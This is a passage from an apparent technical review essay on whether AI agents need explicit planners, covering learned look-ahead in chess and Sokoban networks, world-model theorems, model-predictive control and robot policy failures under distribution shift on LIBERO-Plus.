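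These networks learned from games that Leela had played with search. In early experiments, Monroe and colleagues found that the strength of the searching player mattered far more than the kind of network that guided its search. This supports the idea that the trained networks' skill comes from the search used to produce their training games.

Recognition can occasionally beat search. Monroe and Chalmers describe a position from a computer chess championship in which one side had built a fortress, a defence that the stronger side cannot break down. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still rated the game as almost certainly won for the stronger side. Without any search, the network assigned a 76 percent probability to a draw and 93 percent to the only move that saved the game, which ended in a draw. The researchers picked this example because it is striking, so it can't be used to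 estimate how often such cases occur. But it shows why more search is not always better. None of the lines Stockfish examined reached the point where the attack visibly fails, but a network that has learned the pattern can recognise it immediately.

Miłosz and colleagues tested whether a searchless network could improve without a searching teacher by having the *Chessformer* policy network play against itself and learn only from the results. The best version gained about 17 Elo points, though the researchers warn that some of this is luck because they report the best of many runs. The original network did worse on longer checkmates, solving 99.9 percent of positions with a checkmate in one move, 98.8 percent in two, 92.6 percent in three, 77.2 percent in four and 58.0 percent in five. Self-play raised the figure for four moves to about 81 percent. A planner can help most in long forced sequences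 because it can check each line exactly.

The same paper shows that a policy can score higher on a benchmark and still play worse overall. Miłosz and colleagues trained one copy of the network on puzzles alone. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9 to 96.8 percent, the highest in the study, but its rating fell by 258 points, and it lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original network. A puzzle always has a winning move to find, but most positions in a real game do not, and training on puzzles made the network worse at those.

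All the strongest engines still search. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that one program's rating rose from 1658 Elo with its policy alone to 3251 with 100,000 searches per move, which took under five seconds on a consumer graphics card. The returns diminish, and the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. In chess, a policy alone is enough to beat very good humans in fast games, but not to match a planner with an equally good network and a few seconds to search.

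### A Sokoban agent that plans internally

In the cases so far, the network learned from a separate planner. A network might also learn its own planning procedure. The best-studied case is the model-free Sokoban agent of Bush and colleagues. Agents of this type do better at Sokoban than MuZero, which searches with a learned world model. Good play alone does not prove that an agent plans, because a large enough collection of rules of thumb could produce the same moves, so Bush and colleagues examined the network's internal activity.

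The agent plays on an 8 × 8 board with four boxes and four targets. Its network has three layers, and each layer has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. The network updates these memories three times before each move.

The researchers first looked for signs of future moves in the memories. They used linear probes, which are very simple classifiers that make predictions from a weighted sum of the 32 numbers at one square. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if it ever did, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if ever. Both did far better than similar probes given only the board. A weighted sum is too simple to find a route through a maze, so the network must already have worked out much of the answer. The predictions usually form connected paths from boxes to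 targets when drawn on the board as arrows.

The researchers then checked whether these apparent plans develop as a search would. In 1,000 episodes, they forced the agent to stand still for the first five steps, which gave its network 15 extra updates. Over those updates, the probes predicted the agent's later actions more accurately. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and some changed when an attractive route turned out to be blocked. The agent began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the same point in training as the plans became readable.

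None of this proves that the plans affect behaviour, since a network could represent its future moves as a by-product of choosing them some other way. To test whether they do, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They then edited the agent's memory, adding the pattern that the probe associates with "never" at squares along the short route and the pattern for the direction they wanted at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

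| Edit to the third layer | Success with the probe's patterns | Success with random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect the agent's own path | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Redirect the route of a box | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The box result is the more convincing of the two because random patterns almost never redirected the boxes. Their effect on the agent's own path varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points, so the 27.8 percent baseline is unreliable. Edits to the first layer moved the box along the longer route in only 56.2 percent of cases, so the effect depends on where in the network the researchers intervene. Still, it is hard to see why changing a by-product would make the agent carry out a different plan from start to finish. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a later study of the same kind of agent, analyses individual filters in the network to explain how its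 planning algorithm works.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela's policy network is strong enough without search to raise the same question of whether it only recognises patterns or also considers later moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, chose puzzles where later moves ought to matter. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solves and a weaker network does not.

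Their main method was activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle, then on an almost identical position with a different best move. They copied the internal activity for one square from the second run into the first and measured the change in the probability that the network would choose the original puzzle's best move, which should fall if the copied activity matters.

The strongest evidence comes from the square where the player's second move will land, after the opponent's reply. Patching this square in the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50 to 13 percent. Patching whichever unrelated square had the largest effect reduced the log odds by an average of 0.55, equivalent to a fall from 50 to 37 percent. A simple probe could also identify the player's second move from the network's activity with 92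 percent accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and compare alternative lines, though how much it does so depends heavily on the position.

A network can find the right move internally and still play another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's policy network would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the correct solution but the final output did not. Almost half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The signs of look-ahead were present as usual, but the last layers shifted the choice towards safe, quiet moves and away from the sacrifices that most solutions required. When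 the researchers adjusted the network's activity to counter this shift, it recovered 71.7 percent of the lost solutions.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, describe a position where White can checkmate in one move, but the network gives that move a probability of 28.8 percent and prefers another at 35.8 percent. Even the most basic search would have found the checkmate and played it. The main weakness of relying on internal planning is that a trained network's plan is only one of several influences on its output, and a habit that is sensible in most positions can outweigh it. An explicit planner avoids this because it is programmed to choose its action by comparing the options.

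### Planning a rhyme

Language models produce text one token, or word fragment, at a time, but there is evidence that they can plan ahead. In 2025, Anthropic traced the internal activity of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. The first line of one couplet ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit" as a possible final word, and it then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green" and did not rhyme.

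This resembles the Sokoban experiment, because changing the representation of a future action changed the steps leading up to it. The plan is only a few words long, though, and working towards one outcome is a weaker form of planning than comparing several. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) proposes much simpler tests for this kind of implicit planning and applies them to rhymes and question answering. These tests are useful because the original method takes a lot of work for each model.

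### What a general agent must have learned

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works. The result holds for any network and any training method. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that "world model" has several meanings; here it means an estimate of the transition probabilities, p(s′|s, a).

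The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its rules never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other and always sees the state completely. The agent receives a goal as an input and chooses its actions without randomness. For every goal made up of at most n steps, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can give this agent goals and watch its choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

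|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose an action works half the time and δ is 0.1. If the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, the estimate is within about 0.11 of the truth. At 201 steps, it is within about 0.05. Agents that can handle longer goals must have learned more accurate models.

The proof works by offering the agent a choice of bets. For example, suppose a robot arm's grasp succeeds 70 percent of the time. Its goal is either to press a left button and then have at most k of its next 100 grasps succeed, or to press a right button and then have more than k succeed. When k is 50, a competent agent presses the right button, because more than 50 successes are very likely. When k is 90, it presses the left button. It switches when k is near 70, and the switching point reveals the success rate. Repeating this for every action in every state recovers the whole model.

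Agents that optimize only for the immediate result of their next action are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not have learned the transition probabilities. So the theorem has little bearing on a policy that handles one short task, such as a single grasp, and more on one that pursues many different multi-step goals.

Some of the assumptions are stronger than necessary. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that the agent sees only in part. The new proof also requires competence at only a much smaller set of goals. In an experiment by Richens and colleagues, the method recovered a fairly accurate model of an environment with 20 states and five actions, even though the agent violated their assumptions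 by failing completely at some goals.

The theorem helps defenders of reactive policies because it means that a sufficiently capable policy cannot be just a set of reflexes. But it proves only that the policy contains the information in a world model. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, it does not prove that the agent uses a world model to plan. They also argue, in favour of planners, that if a general agent has to learn a world model anyway, designers lose one of their main reasons for avoiding explicit ones.

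The error bound is also loose for rare events. With δ at 0.1 and goals of 201 steps, the permitted error for an event that happens 1 percent of the time is slightly more than 1 percentage point. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's standard of competence while treating that event as impossible. This matters to the person deploying the robot if the event is hot tea landing on a child. The theorem also covers only new goals under fixed rules. According to Richens and colleagues, adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old one.

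### Are these only special cases?

A sceptic can fairly object that the direct evidence for internal planning comes from a few systems in narrow settings. Sokoban and chess have small boards, fixed rules and no hidden information, and both allow almost unlimited practice. Jenner and colleagues selected positions where look-ahead was likely, and they do not claim that Leela uses it everywhere. Bush and colleagues write that whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment "remains unanswered". A household robot trained on a few thousand demonstrations has had far less practice, and it may not have needed to plan if copying the demonstrator was enough to do well in training.

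But the cases have little in common except that nobody built a planner into the network. The Sokoban agent learned by trial and error, Leela's policy network by imitating a search, and Claude largely by predicting text. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban agent with a different type of network. If planning appears under such different kinds of training, it is probably not a quirk of one design. A single clear case is also enough to refute the claim that a network without a built-in planner cannot plan.

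## The case that new situations need explicit planning

The Sokoban agent and Leela's networks planned under rules that never changed. Advocates of explicit planning worry more about a rule, an obstacle or a goal changing after training. A reactive policy would then keep producing actions that suited the old conditions, while a planner can work out new ones.

The best-known advocate of this view is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who now chairs AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to build world models. At a robotics workshop in November 2026, he compared reactive policies to "System 1", psychologists' term for acting without conscious thought, as when someone gets up from a chair. For complex tasks he wants "System 2", in which a machine searches for actions whose predicted results meet its goal. In the same talk, transcribed in 网易's *LeCun：AI 研究者应放弃四条技术路线，别把重点放在 LLM 上* (2026), he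 said the test of intelligence is how fast a system can solve a problem it never trained on.

In a lecture at Brown University that April, Yann LeCun complained that almost no current agents can predict the outcome of their actions. He called acting without such predictions "a very bad way to produce an action" and perhaps a dangerous one (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that predicting consequences is "the only way to build an agentic system that is reliable".

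"Only" is stronger than LeCun's examples support. In *World Models*, the slides for his April lecture, LeCun (2026) points out that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours, while carmakers still have no fully self-driving car. He attributes this to the mental models of the world that people learn long before their first driving lesson. That is a good argument for giving machines general knowledge, but the theorem of Richens and colleagues implies that a reactive policy can have such knowledge too. The case for planning also requires that the agent use this knowledge afresh when it decides.

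### A blocked corridor

A small example shows why that might matter. A robot starts at S and has to reach G, and # marks a wall:

```
o  o  o  o
o  #  #  o
S  o  o  G
```

The short corridor runs along the bottom and takes three moves. The long one goes up and around and takes seven. Both are too narrow to turn around in, so the robot's only choice is at S. Reaching G earns a reward of 1, and with γ at 0.9, each extra move reduces the value of that reward by a tenth. After enough Q-learning, the stored values at S are:

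Q(S, right) = 0.9² = 0.81

Q(S, up) = 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.531

The robot therefore goes right. Suppose someone then closes the entrance to the short corridor. The robot moves right, hits the new wall and stays at S, where going right still has the highest stored value. If training has ended, the values won't change, and the robot will keep pushing against the wall until someone stops it.

If the robot is still learning, each bump lowers the value of going right, but only slightly. The bump earns no reward and leads back to S, where the best stored value is the mistaken one. With a learning rate η of 0.5, the update is:

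Q(S, right) ← Q(S, right) + 0.5 [ 0 + 0.9 Q(S, right) − Q(S, right) ] = 0.95 Q(S, right)

| Choice at S | After training | After 1 bump | After 5 bumps | After 8 bumps | After 9 bumps | Recomputed with the new wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.627 | 0.537 | 0.511 | 0.478 |
| Up | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |

The robot hits the wall nine times before it tries the detour, and would hit it 42 times with η at 0.1. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* makes the general point that a model-free system can't adapt its policy to a change until it directly experiences the long-term consequences.

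A planner stores a map of where each move leads. When someone tells it about the wall, it changes one entry, so that moving right from S leads back to S, and recomputes both values. Moving right would now waste a move before the long route, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.531, or 0.478, and the planner goes up on its first attempt. If nobody tells it about the wall, it hits the wall once, corrects the map and then goes up. But a planner that never updates its map would get stuck just as the policy did.

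A change of goal favours the planner even more. If the reward moves to a cell in the long corridor, the stored values still lead the agent to G, while the planner's map remains correct.

蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for taxi routes in New York. The model produced sensible routes between two places but did badly when it had to make a detour. According to 蒋, this was because it had learned descriptions of journeys and had no mental map from which to work out a different one.

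Training with walls in varied places could have taught a policy to take the detour, provided it could see the walls. The corridor example therefore supports explicit planning only when designers did not anticipate the change or when there are too many possible changes to cover in training.

### Habits in animals

Psychologists use a similar test, called reward devaluation, to distinguish habits from goal-directed actions in animals. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food less attractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill elsewhere. When they return the rat to the lever, they withhold the food, so the rat can't learn by pressing that the reward has become less appealing. A rat that now presses less must be combining its knowledge of what the lever does with the food's new value, while one that presses as much as before is acting out of habit.

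Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain runs two kinds of reinforcement learning in parallel. *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards on the competition* describes them as a "tree" that searches a model of the task and a "cache" that stores only which action is expected to bring the most reward. In their account, the system with the less uncertain estimates controls behaviour. Early in training the cached values are unreliable, so the tree controls behaviour and a rat responds when its reward is devalued. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* explains that over-training makes the cached values more certain, and the rat stops responding to devaluation.

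Extra practice under the old conditions made the rats' behaviour less flexible, which is a problem for the idea that a policy needs only more training. The practice also reduced the uncertainty in the rats' cached values just before those values became wrong, much as human experts can be confident in a hunch that no longer applies. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* adds that planning also produces errors, because the calculation is difficult, and suggests that constantly changing mazes may keep the planning system in control.

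The two systems may not be as separate as the theory implies. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, found that people's choices in a multistep task reflected both systems, as did a brain signal that researchers had associated with model-free learning alone. The comparison with machines is also inexact. A cached value doesn't account for the food's current worth, but many robot policies receive their goal as an input and can respond to a new goal if it resembles those in their training.

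### Can language models plan?

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) makes the related argument that language models cannot reliably plan or check their own plans. Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, and colleagues proposed that a language model generate plans and that separate programs, with explicit models of the task, verify them. In the corridor, such a verifier would reject any plan that starts by moving right, and the language model would have to generate another.

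Kambhampati's more recent statements are about models that write out reasoning before they answer. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), he calls what they do "approximate retrieval", which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. "Most of the time they probably are not learning the algorithm," he says. In 2025 his lab replaced a model's correct reasoning text with incorrect or irrelevant text and found that its performance on a formal reasoning task did not suffer.

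That experiment is good evidence that written reasoning need not be the plan a model follows, but it does not show that the model has no plan, since the Sokoban agent planned without writing anything. In the same article, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI responds to an earlier Apple study that found reasoning models collapse on harder puzzles. He says the result reflected a quirk of training that newer models no longer have. In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. It is now too strong to say that such systems can't plan, since they can produce long, original arguments.

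Success in mathematics is weaker evidence about changed conditions, however, because the rules of logic stay the same and someone can check a proof before relying on it. Kambhampati's proposal for external checks has held up better than the claim in his 2024 title. He notes that many of the best agents already run inside ordinary software that guides and verifies their output. *Planning in the LLM Era* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026) favours using a language model to write a solver for a whole family of problems. People can verify such a solver once, then run it with little computation and handle a new wall by changing the input.

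### Searching a tree of possibilities

A planner can rarely examine every sequence of actions. With four actions available at each step, there are already about a million sequences of ten steps. Monte Carlo tree search spends its effort on the promising ones. In the version that AlphaZero uses, each simulation has four stages:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves it has already examined, choosing at each position the move with the highest score.
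2. When it reaches a position it has not examined, it adds that position to the tree.
3. A network estimates the chance of winning from there and assigns a prior probability to each possible next move.
4. The program passes the estimate back along the path and updates the average result of every move on it.

The score in the first stage balances a move's results so far against how little the program has explored it:

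score(a) = Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average result of move a, P(a) is the network's prior probability for it, n(a) is how many times the search has tried it, N is how many times the search has visited the position, and c sets how much the search explores. After the last simulation, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

Suppose the network gives a capture a prior of 0.8 and a quiet move 0.2, but lines that start with the capture are worth 0.3 on average and those that start with the quiet move 0.6. If c is 1 and untried moves start with a Q of 0, the first eight simulations all try the capture. The ninth tries the quiet move, which receives about 350 of the first 400 simulations. The search therefore chooses the quiet move because of its better results, even though the prior led it to try the capture first.

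Tree search of this kind suits games better than mazes. Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026), in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, note that it works poorly in puzzles where reward is rare or delayed. They instead use best-first search, which keeps a list of all the untried moves it has found and always tries the most promising one next, wherever it is in the tree. In the corridor, the old values would lead it to try right first. Its map would show that this leads back to S, which it has already examined, so it would add nothing to the list. It would then try up, the only move left, and follow the long corridor to G.

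Aichmüller and colleagues then train a network on the results of these searches. After training on block-stacking problems with fewer than 30 blocks, the network solved problems with 488 blocks without any search. This counts against the need for explicit planning in new situations, since the problems were far larger than any in training, although the rules for moving blocks were the same.

### Planning a few steps, acting and replanning

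Robots mostly use model-predictive control, the loop of planning, acting and replanning that V-JEPA 2-AC follows. The planner looks for the sequence of H actions with the lowest predicted cost:

minimise c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(s_H−1, a_H−1) + V(s_H)

The world model predicts each state s from the previous state and action, c is the cost of a step, and V estimates the cost remaining after the last step. The robot carries out only the first action, a₀, before it solves the problem again. LeCun's design adds "guardrail" costs for unsafe predicted states, such as a hand too close to a child. He recommends that researchers abandon reinforcement learning in favour of this method, except to correct the world model or the estimate of future cost when a plan's outcome differs from the prediction.

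Replanning can compensate for a poor model. Suppose a robot arm has to lift a cup 50 cm to a shelf in movements of at most 5 cm, but the cup is heavier than expected and each movement covers only 90 percent of the intended distance. If the arm carries out ten planned movements without checking its position, it stops 5 cm short. If it measures the remaining distance and plans again after each movement, it is within a millimetre of the shelf after twelve movements.

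Planning with a short horizon can also repeat old habits. Many planners look a few steps ahead and use a learned estimate for everything after that. In the corridor, a planner that has the new wall on its map but still uses the old stored values after its last step may keep pushing against the wall. If it plans H moves ahead, pushing right every time leaves it at S, where the old value is 0.81, so the plan appears to be worth 0.9^H × 0.81. The detour is worth 0.531. Pushing appears better when H is less than four, the two are equal at four, and the detour appears better from five.

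### Where planners fail

The most obvious objection is that a planner is only as good as its world model. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers from LeCun's own circle show that current world models are brittle. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom 蒋 quotes, says it is unclear what a world model should represent, or whether having one would produce the flexible intelligence that supporters of world models want. Supporters reply that a model is easier to repair than a policy, since correcting one fact about the corridor corrects every plan that passes through it. That is true of a map with separate entries, but a neural network has no single entry for a wall that could be corrected. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes work by Ying Wang, LeCun and others on a world model that responds during planning to mismatches between its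 predictions and the world, for example when an object weighs less than expected.

Prediction errors also grow with the length of the plan. If each predicted step adds an error of ε and multiplies the existing error by L, the total after H steps is ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1). With ε at 1 mm and L at 1.2, the error is about 26 mm after 10 steps and 187 mm after 20. Replanning helps only if the first action was reasonable, and a bad long-range prediction can make the first action wrong. LeCun proposes planning at several levels of detail. Someone going from an office in New York to Paris plans to reach the airport, which requires finding a taxi, which requires walking down to the street, and they need precise predictions only for the next few steps. He presents this as a long-term vision, so it is more a research programme than a proven remedy.

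Better search can make a flawed model more dangerous, because the planner selects the actions that look best, and some look good only because the model is wrong. If 800 movements are equally good but their predicted scores have independent, normally distributed errors, the one with the highest score will be overrated by about 3.2 standard deviations on average, compared with about 1.5 for ten movements. Guardrails don't solve this, because they apply to predicted states. If the model wrongly predicts that a full cup will stay level, the planner applies no penalty for spilling tea. Engineers can train several models and penalise actions on which the models disagree, although models trained on the same data may share a mistake.

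Finally, planning takes time. V-JEPA 2-AC needed 16 seconds per action, and some world-model researchers now want to remove the search. 机器之心's *世界模型不再「盲搜」9000次* (2026) describes INTACT, a method that generates actions directly from an intended result without sampling candidates, and contrasts it with 9,000 "blind" searches. Supporters of planning can accept acting without search for fast movements, since LeCun assigns getting out of a chair to System 1. A robot could plan its route slowly and leave its balance to a reactive policy, but that policy would still have to handle an unexpectedly wet floor.

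## Does a regular environment make a policy reliable?

A regular environment does not guarantee a reliable policy. Kahneman and Klein require high validity, a stable link between cues and outcomes, but this is a property of the environment. A policy may not have learned those cues, or the cues it learned may not work where it is used. For example, a robot may slip on a wet floor even though the same physics applies as on a dry one and its camera can often detect the shine.

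### Three sources of failure

Sometimes no cue predicts the outcome. Suppose that one cup in fifty has a crack too fine for the camera to see and breaks in the gripper. Any policy that relies on the camera will then fail about 2 percent of the time. For a single decision, the lowest failure rate that any agent can reach is

E_x [ min_a P(failure | x, a) ]

where x is what the agent observes, a is its action, and E_x is the average over observations. More training can't get below this limit, and neither can a planner with the same camera. Only a new cue can, such as a sensor that taps the cup and listens.

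In other cases the cue exists but the policy never learned it. A handle shows where to grip a mug, but a policy trained only on cups without handles has had no chance to learn this. Training it on mugs would probably help.

Failures are hardest to detect in what Hogarth calls wicked environments, where cues that held in training don't hold in use. If the cup stood on the left of the table in every demonstration, a policy could learn to reach left instead of finding the cup. It would pass every test that resembled its training but miss the cup when someone put it on the right. Another thousand demonstrations with the cup on the left wouldn't help, because reaching left would be correct in all of them.

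Only the hidden crack is an example of low validity. A policy can fail on the mug or the misplaced cup even in a perfectly regular environment.

### How much a change can cost

A simple bound limits how much harm a change in conditions can do. Let P be the distribution of situations in training and Q the distribution in use. The total variation distance between them is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

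This is the share of probability that has to move to turn P into Q. It is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they have no situation in common. For any loss ℓ between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a failure and 0 for a success,

| E_Q[ℓ] − E_P[ℓ] | ≤ TV(P, Q)

In the worst case, the policy always fails in the situations that became more common and always succeeds in those that became rarer. Its failure rate then rises by exactly the probability that moved from the rarer situations to the more common ones. This holds only if x includes everything that affects the outcome, such as how slippery the cup is. Otherwise a change in the rules could cause failures without changing the distribution of x.

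Suppose a policy fails on 2 percent of familiar inputs, and 10 percent of the inputs it meets in use are unfamiliar. If it fails on a fraction u of the unfamiliar ones, its total failure rate is

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × u

The overall failure rate is 1.8 percent if the policy never fails on unfamiliar inputs and 11.8 percent if it always does. The general bound is slightly higher, at 12 percent, because it ignores the known failure rate on familiar inputs. A user who can tolerate a 5 percent failure rate needs the policy to succeed on at least 68 percent of unfamiliar inputs, and tests on familiar inputs can't show whether it will.

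The bound is often useless for robots that work from images. If someone moves the camera by a few centimetres, a person would hardly notice the change, but practically every image differs from every training image. The distance is then close to 1, and the bound allows any failure rate. Only an experiment can show whether a policy copes with the change.

### Seven changes to a simulated kitchen

LIBERO is a widely used set of 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm, with 50 human demonstrations of each. By 2025, several policies succeeded in more than 95 percent of attempts. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten trained models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, changing one aspect of the tasks at a time. The ten included π0, the predecessor of π0.5, and a model that had also learned to predict the future.

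| Change | What the researchers altered | π0's success rate | Range across the ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.2% | 76.5–97.6% |
| Camera viewpoint | Distance, angle and aim of the outside camera | 15.8% | 0.3–66.4% |
| Arm's starting pose | Joint angles at the start | 6.6% | 4.1–50.3% |
| Instruction | Wording, with distracting detail or indirect descriptions | 61.0% | 26.8–83.6% |
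| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 79.6% | 4.4–91.6% |
| Background | Textures of the room and work surface | 78.5% | 14.5–92.5% |
| Sensor noise | Blur and other image distortions | 79.4% | 12.2–79.4% |
| Object layout | Extra objects, or a target in a new place | 70.4% | 31.6–77.1% |

Moving the camera or the arm made π0's performance collapse, while changing the background lowered it by only about 16 points. Some of the changes doubled the camera's distance or swung it far around the scene, so Fei and colleagues' description of them as modest is not always accurate. Even so, the objects remained in view, and a person steering the arm could have adapted.

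LIBERO's simulator is completely regular, and none of these changes alters its physics, so low validity can't explain the failures. A later policy trained on the same LIBERO demonstrations succeeds in 91 percent of the tasks with a moved camera, which confirms that the cues were available and π0 had not learned to use them.

Part of the remedy is to give a policy stable cues. One model in the study, OpenVLA-OFT, has a second camera on the arm's wrist and succeeded 59.7 percent of the time when the outside camera moved, compared with 16.8 percent for a version without the wrist camera. The wrist camera's view depends on where the hand is relative to the object, so moving the outside camera doesn't change it.

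Real kitchens usually change in more than one way at once. When Fei and colleagues combined pairs of changes, OpenVLA-OFT did worse than would be expected from the effect of each change alone. A test that varies one thing at a time can therefore make a policy look safer than it is.

### Positions instead of objects

Further tests suggest that π0 and several other models had learned where the target object usually stood instead of the right cues. Fei and colleagues separated layout changes that added unfamiliar objects to the scene from those that moved the target object. Adding objects barely affected these models, while moving the target hurt their performance much more.

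The researchers then left the instruction blank. On the LIBERO tasks that involve picking out a particular object, OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well as with the real instruction. It got much worse only on the longest tasks. Finally, they changed the target in both the instruction and the success criterion, for example from "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce" when both were on the table. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually still reached for the soup.

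Given these results, OpenVLA-OFT's 81.5 percent success rate with reworded instructions may not reflect a good grasp of language, because a policy that hardly uses the instruction will also keep working when the wording changes.

*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the structure of robot data. One demonstration contains many images and movements but only a single instruction, so the training data varies far more in its images than in its instructions. If a scene always comes with the same task, the image alone is enough to predict the movement. Xu and colleagues tested policies on LIBERO-PRO, another altered version of LIBERO, with objects in swapped positions and with instructions that named a different object. π0 never succeeded. Their own method first uses only images to train the part of the network that produces movements, then adds language. Its best version had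 an average success rate of 27 percent, which is still far too low to rely on.

### Causal confusion

Researchers had described misleading cues in imitation learning years before these tests. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan and colleagues argued that a cloned policy can misidentify what caused the expert's actions. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues write that a policy with this problem typically has low error on recorded data but performs poorly once it is in control.

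A policy can match a driver's recorded actions almost perfectly and still fail when it controls the car. Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 30 seconds and the recording contains ten decisions per second. In 299 of the 300 decisions, the right action is to stay still, as the driver did a moment before. A policy that always repeats the previous action is therefore 99.7 percent accurate on this recording, but it would never drive off if it controlled the car. Although the traffic light caused the driver's actions, the previous action predicted them almost as well and was easier to learn.

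This is the "copycat problem", which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats as a widespread form of causal confusion. It can make extra information harmful, because a policy can copy its past actions more easily when it observes them. The position of the soup tin in LIBERO is like the previous action in the car, since both predicted the demonstrator's movement in training without causing it.

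De Haan and colleagues trained a policy that could work under many different assumptions about which observations matter, then tried these out in the environment to find the right one. They validated this only in fairly simple synthetic settings. Pfrommer and colleagues instead varied the starting state, which engineers can usually control, to find observations that the policy should ignore. They tested this on two simple control problems. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls the whole family of problems "a standing hazard of imitation learning" and states that each form has so far needed its own fix, unless an expert is available to correct the policy as it runs.

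Recorded data alone often can't reveal the mistake. If two cues always occur together in the recordings, a policy that uses the wrong one gets the same score as a policy that uses the right one. Someone has to separate the cues, either by collecting demonstrations in which one occurs without the other or by testing the policy in those situations.

### What a year of training changed

To address this, Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful demonstrations with altered scenes and continued training OpenVLA-OFT on them. Later policies did as well as the retrained OpenVLA-OFT, or better, without training on the altered tasks. The table uses the final LIBERO-Plus benchmark, which has 10,030 tasks in five levels of difficulty. π0's scores differ slightly from those above because the researchers filtered and rebalanced the tasks for the final benchmark.

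| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT, retrained on altered scenes | ABot-M0, October 2026 | CogACT2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 13.8% | 92.8% | 65.7% | 91.1% |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.0% | 30.3% | 60.8% | 93.0% |
| Instruction | 58.8% | 85.8% | 83.9% | 95.5% |
| Lighting | 85.0% | 94.9% | 94.9% | 99.6% |
| Background | 81.4% | 93.9% | 94.1% | 99.4% |
| Sensor noise | 79.0% | 89.3% | 90.2% | 95.9% |
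| Object layout | 68.9% | 77.6% | 79.1% | 90.2% |
| All tasks | 53.6% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 94.6% |

Retraining OpenVLA-OFT on altered scenes almost solved the camera problem but did little to help it handle changes in the arm's starting pose, so adding examples of a change does not guarantee that a policy learns to handle it.

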